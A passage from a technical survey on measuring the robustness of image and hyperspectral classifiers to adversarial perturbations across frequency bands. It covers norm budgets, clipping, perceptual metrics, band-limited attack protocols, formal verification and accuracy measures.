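This protection is less certain in a deep network. The attack used in training took only five steps and might miss smooth perturbations that a dedicated search would find. The protection also may not extend to perturbations larger than the training budget of 8/255. For example, brightening every band by 20/255 is well over that budget but might pass for a change in sunlight. AT-RA's random brightness changes may help against such perturbations because they alter the whole spectrum smoothly, but training on random changes gives weaker protection than training on adversarial ones.

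Adversarial training could make smooth perturbations relatively more effective. If it mainly shrinks weights that alternate in sign between bands, the remaining weights will keep the same sign over long stretches of wavelength, so the best signed attack will rarely change sign and will look smooth. Attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers show a similar shift towards low spatial frequencies. If the same shift occurs along wavelength, attacks computed on an AT-RA network should look less like a sawtooth than attacks on an ordinary one.

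AT-RA also has no mechanism for removing spatially smooth perturbations at test time. The sharpness change is its only operation that acts as a spatial filter, and it applies only to training images. Shifting or rotating a smooth pattern moves it without weakening it. AT-RA's resistance to these perturbations therefore depends on whether the attacks used in training included such patterns.

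## How robustness is measured across frequencies

A defence may resist smooth perturbations even if it was not trained on them, but testing this requires attacks restricted to low frequencies. Comparing results across frequency bands requires care, because perturbations within the same limit ε can still differ in energy and visibility.

### Equal limits, different energy

The alternating row and the step in the first section changed every pixel by the full ε, so they matched in both norms. Most band-limited perturbations cannot do this, because a wave peaks at only some pixels. The table compares four perturbations of a colour image 224 pixels wide, all with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

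| Perturbation | Root-mean-square change | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| +8 or −8 levels at every value | 8.0 levels | 12.2 |
| One wave, varying along one axis | 5.7 levels | 8.6 |
| One wave, varying along both axes | 4.0 levels | 6.1 |
| Random bell-curve noise | about 1.8 levels | about 2.7 |

The noise is weak because the largest of its 150,528 random draws, which is usually about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, must stay within the limit. The ±8 pattern has four times the energy of the two-axis wave. If an attack in one band can push most pixels to the limit and an attack in another cannot, a difference in success may be due to energy rather than frequency.

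An ℓ2 budget gives every band the same energy, because the DCT preserves ℓ2 length, but the largest change to any one value still depends on the pattern. At an ℓ2 length of 6.1, the two-axis wave changes some values by 8 levels, while a pattern of equal steps changes none by more than 4. It is therefore best to test each band under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and to plot the success rate against the ℓ2 length the attack actually reached.

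### Clipping

Most attacks clip each pixel twice, once to the perturbation budget and once to the valid brightness range. Because clipping treats each pixel separately, it can put energy back into frequencies that a mask has removed.

Suppose a row of eight pixels alternates between levels 255 and 200, and the mask allows only a uniform change. The attacker brightens every pixel by 16. The pixels at 255 cannot get brighter, so after clipping the perturbation is 0, 16, 0, 16 and so on. This is a uniform change of 8 plus an alternating pattern of ±8, each with half of the remaining energy. About 46% of the remaining energy is in the upper half of the DCT frequencies, which the mask excludes.

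Clipping a perturbation to the budget moves less energy to other frequencies than taking its sign. If a low-frequency wave is twice as high as the limit, clipping moves about 5% of the remaining energy. The sign function is the extreme case of clipping and moves 19%. The attacker can avoid this leakage by scaling down the whole perturbation until it fits the budget.

Shrinking the whole perturbation does not work for keeping pixels in the valid range, because if it would brighten even one white pixel, it has to be shrunk to zero. *SmoothFool* (2019), a method for computing smooth perturbations, uses an iterative correction instead of ordinary clipping. It finds the out-of-range pixels, corrects the perturbation with a low-pass filter so that neighbouring pixels change together, and repeats until every pixel is valid.

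*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) avoids clipping because it can leave the optimisation stuck in a flat region. Its attack adjusts an unrestricted variable and uses the tanh function to map it into the permitted range at each pixel. This doesn't confine the perturbation to a frequency band, because the permitted range depends on the photograph, whose texture can still leak into the perturbation.

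According to *SparseFool* (2018), clipping pixel values to the valid range has little effect on the success of ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which change almost every pixel slightly and push few out of range. When an attack changed only a few pixels by large amounts, clipping cut its success rate to 13%. These comparisons don't measure how clipping changes a perturbation's frequencies, and clipping can affect a whole region at once, such as a white sky or a deep shadow. A study of band-limited attacks should therefore report how much of the final perturbation's energy lies outside the intended band.

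### Visibility

Sharma and colleagues inspected examples themselves, without testing other viewers, and judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible at ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 and even 32/255. At 16/255, they could see low-frequency perturbations whenever the mask kept 128 or fewer frequencies along each axis, although the objects remained easy to recognise. If they are right, a low-frequency attack can make a more noticeable change than an unrestricted attack with the same ℓ∞ budget.

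The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a common alternative to pixel norms. It compares the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ of the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, usually in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)} .$$

Identical images score 1, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. In a window with an average level of 128 and a standard deviation of 10, a smooth perturbation that brightens every pixel by 16 leaves the covariance unchanged and gives an SSIM of 0.99 with the usual constants. A fine pattern of ±16 unrelated to the content gives 0.50. The two perturbations have equal ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but SSIM is much higher for the smooth one, which is the kind that Sharma and colleagues could see.

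The metrics also give conflicting results on real attacks. *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared query attacks on ImageNet photographs. The table gives its results for a DenseNet-121.

| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with DCT waves | 4.59 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Their own, in three wavelet bands | 12.53 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
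| Square | 13.66 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Boundary | 13.98 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| GeoDA | 32.99 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

The three attacks with ℓ2 lengths between 12.5 and 14 have SSIM scores from 0.78 to 0.96. GeoDA's perturbations are more than twice as long as the boundary attack's but leave the images closer to the originals, as measured by SSIM.

Zhang and colleagues propose an index, NDV, which divides the ℓ2 length by the number of changed values. They support it with example images, including a local patch that is easier to see than two spread-out perturbations with the same ℓ2 length of 12.8. NDV is of no use for comparing frequency bands, because when a perturbation changes every value, NDV is just the ℓ2 length divided by a constant. It also oddly rates a patch as less visible when the patch is enlarged. If a patch changes $k$ values by the same amount $a$, its ℓ2 length is $a\sqrt{k}$ and its NDV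 is proportional to $a/\sqrt{k}$, which falls as $k$ grows.

LPIPS, another common metric, measures the distance between a neural network's internal features for the original and perturbed images, with weights fitted to human judgements. Shaar and colleagues report it alongside SSIM for their attack on Stable Diffusion's compressed image representation. Blurring the change to that representation raised SSIM from 0.61 to 0.77 and lowered LPIPS from 0.37 to 0.20 (lower is better). The blur also made the perturbations smaller, so the improvement cannot be attributed to smoothness. LPIPS has another weakness here, because adversarial perturbations might disturb the network that computes its features.

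Human tests avoid these problems but are rare and small. In Shaar and colleagues' test, eight viewers noticed DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, least. They took 57.0% of its images for originals, compared with 11.5% and 19.2% for two pixel-norm attacks. A test of how frequency affects visibility would need to show viewers each band at several matched strengths, which this one did not do.

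### Testing one band at a time

A fair comparison of bands combines several precautions:

1. Divide the DCT grid into bands with equal numbers of coefficients, and give each boundary as a wavelength in pixels.
2. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) separately in each band. Apply the mask inside the optimisation and again to the final perturbation.
3. Use several budgets, including some small enough for the attack to fail on many images.
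4. Add random noise of the same ℓ2 length in each band, to separate sensitivity to any change from sensitivity to a computed one.
5. Include the defence in the attack. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws. If it contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
6. For transfer attacks, use both cleanly and adversarially trained surrogates.
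7. Plot the energy of the final perturbation by frequency, after all clipping and rounding.

Large perturbation budgets can hide differences between frequency bands, and may have done so in the test by Wani and colleagues, where the choice of measure affected the result more than the band did. Unrestricted PGD had a success rate of 81.3% but changed the model's answer on 95.3% of the questions, probably in part because the second figure also counts answers that were wrong before the attack.

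The surrogates in step 6 can reverse a conclusion, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' attacks on NasNet.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) shows why a defence needs to be tested outside the frequencies it was built for. It presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, based on the assumption that perturbations lie mainly at middle and high frequencies. The defence scored 57.3% against a patch attack, compared with 30.0% for a rival defence, but only 3.7% against an attack that changed colours across the whole image. The paper attributes this failure to misleading content that survives low-pass filtering. A colour attack has no small ℓ∞ limit, so the result does not show how the defence would perform against low-frequency PGD at an ordinary budget.

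A narrower test can still support an equally narrow claim. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an image classifier partly on the predictions of a model for event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. They claim improved robustness to adversarial perturbations only up to 1/255, and say they did not test larger perturbations or run AutoAttack. They also tested random noise band by band and found the largest benefit at high frequencies. Band-limited PGD would be the next step, because a model can tolerate random noise in a band where adversarial perturbations still fool it.

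It should also be clear whether the energy plot in step 7 shows the average or total energy in each band. Shaar and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the perturbation and average the energy over rings at equal distances from zero frequency. Outer rings contain more coefficients, so the average can look flat even when most of the energy is at high frequencies. White noise, for example, has the same average energy at every frequency, but only about 20% of its total energy lies in the lower half of the range, measured by distance from zero frequency. Plotting both the average and the total for each band avoids this confusion.

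Comparing clean and attacked images band by band can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two images in each wavelet band and concluded that perturbations are concentrated in the bands where the similarity is low. But the similarity also depends on the photograph's energy in that band. If a perturbation has one unit of energy in each of two bands and is perpendicular to the photograph in both, the similarity is 0.995 where the photograph has 100 units and 0.71 where it has one, even though the perturbation is equally strong in both bands.

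### What an unrestricted attack can miss

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four pixel-norm attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and one is a query attack that changes random squares. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. None of the attacks is restricted by frequency, so in principle they cover both low and high frequencies.

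If $S$ is the set of all perturbations within the budget and $S_B$ contains those that also lie in a band $B$, then

$$\max_{\delta \in S_B} J(x+\delta,y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} J(x+\delta,y) .$$

A perfect unrestricted attack would therefore always do at least as well as a band-limited one. Real attacks stop after a limited number of steps, which is why the low-frequency mask could strengthen some of Sharma and colleagues' white-box attacks. If a band-limited attack raises the loss more than the unrestricted attack at the same budget, the unrestricted attack has not found the maximum and needs more steps or restarts.

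That check requires the masked perturbation to stay within the budget, but masking can raise the peak of a signed pattern. For example, if a mask keeps only the fundamental frequency of a square wave with amplitude ε, the result peaks at about 1.27ε.

The inequality does not apply to transfer, because the attacker maximises the surrogate's loss, not the target's. More steps may only overfit the perturbation to the surrogate's high-frequency weaknesses. Running AutoAttack on the target does not measure the risk from transfer attacks. An evaluation can add band-limited attacks to AutoAttack and count an image as robust only if the target classifies it correctly under every attack.

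### Formal verification

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. Formal verification instead computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, and certifies an image if the bounds show that the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set.

Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, define the set of allowed perturbations by limits on Fourier coefficients. They place an inverse Fourier transform in front of the classifier as extra network layers. The transform is linear, so existing verification software can propagate the bounds through both it and the classifier. The sets can describe perturbations ranging from smooth changes in brightness to high-frequency noise. Training with these sets raised verified robustness by up to 50%.

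The certificate covers only some of the perturbations that the ℓ∞ pixel budget allows. Suppose 49 waves can vary independently, and no combination may change a pixel by more than 8 levels. All 49 could peak at the same pixel, so each is limited to an amplitude of 8/49, or about 0.16 of a level. A single wave with an amplitude of 8 levels is within the ℓ∞ budget but far outside the certified set. The experiments also used small networks, with seven layers and ten classes.

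Related work verifies robustness to filters, which change an image in proportion to its own content. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio handle camera shake and similar blurs, again by adding a linear layer in front of the network. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues address the general problem of pixels changing together according to a pattern. They call this a significant gap in current verification, which mostly lets each input value vary independently.

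*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) uses an attack to measure the robustness of sound classifiers and leaves verification to future work. The attack multiplies each frequency band of a recording by a constant between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, as a different microphone might. Choosing these 64 or 128 constants with a version of PGD greatly reduced accuracy on three audio datasets. Training on such filters helped but took up to ten times as long.

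One of their results shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the attacker can silence the recording by setting every constant to zero, yet neither PGD nor random search found this solution reliably. This may be partly because the published update sums the gradients for each band but omits the weighting by the recording's values that the chain rule requires.

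The problem of visibility also arises in verification. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out that a verifier may report a violation that an expert in the subject would not accept as one. A visible change in shading is not necessarily a false positive, because the classifier has made a real error if people can still easily recognise the object.

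### Accuracy on hyperspectral scenes

Hyperspectral studies usually report three measures. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of test pixels of class $i$ that the classifier assigns to class $j$, with $K$ classes and $N$ test pixels. Write $n_{i\cdot}$ for the number of pixels in class $i$ and $n_{\cdot i}$ for the number assigned to it. Overall accuracy (OA), average accuracy (AA) and Cohen's kappa (κ) are

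$$\mathrm{OA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ii}, \qquad \mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{n_{i\cdot}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mathrm{OA}-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i n_{i\cdot}\,n_{\cdot i} .$$

Overall accuracy is the share of all pixels classified correctly, while average accuracy gives every class equal weight. Kappa subtracts $p_e$, the accuracy expected if the classifier assigned labels at random in the same proportions.

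Indian Pines has a corn class with 1,428 pixels and an oats class with 20. If an attack makes a perfect classifier label all of these pixels as corn, overall accuracy on the two classes falls only to 98.6%, but average accuracy falls to 50% and kappa to zero.

### Overlapping patches

All three measures overstate robustness when training and test patches overlap. Two 9 × 9 patches centred on neighbouring pixels share 72 of their 81 pixels, and two 32 × 32 patches share 97%. If a study trains on a random 5% of a scene's pixels and tests on the rest, the chance that a 9 × 9 test patch has at least one training pixel among the 80 around its centre is $1 - 0.95^{80}$, or about 98%.

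When training and test patches overlap, the classifier has already seen much of the test data, which inflates clean accuracy. Adversarial training has the same problem, because the classifier trains on perturbed versions of test pixels. A defence that memorises the scene could appear robust but fail on a new scene. To prevent this, a study can take training and test pixels from separate regions, with centres at least nine pixels apart along one axis for 9 × 9 patches. Testing on a different scene with the same classes is stricter.

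### Change along wavelength

Changes along wavelength must be measured separately, because spatial frequency does not describe how a perturbation alters a spectrum. One measure is the difference between neighbouring bands. If a pixel has a level of 128 in every band, adding 8 to every band leaves this difference at zero, while alternately adding and subtracting 8 raises it to 16.

The spectral angle, which is the angle between the clean and attacked spectra as vectors, also distinguishes these two changes. It is zero for the uniform change and about 3.6 degrees for the alternating one. Because the angle ignores overall brightness, it can miss a large uniform change, so it should be used alongside the norms.

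A DCT along all three axes of the cube gives a fuller account by dividing the perturbation's energy into four groups, according to whether it is smooth or fine in space and smooth or fine along wavelength. Running PGD within each group would show whether a defence that resists perturbations that are fine along wavelength also resists smooth ones. If the classifier works on principal components, the perturbation has to be converted back to the original bands before the DCT, because neighbouring components do not correspond to neighbouring wavelengths.
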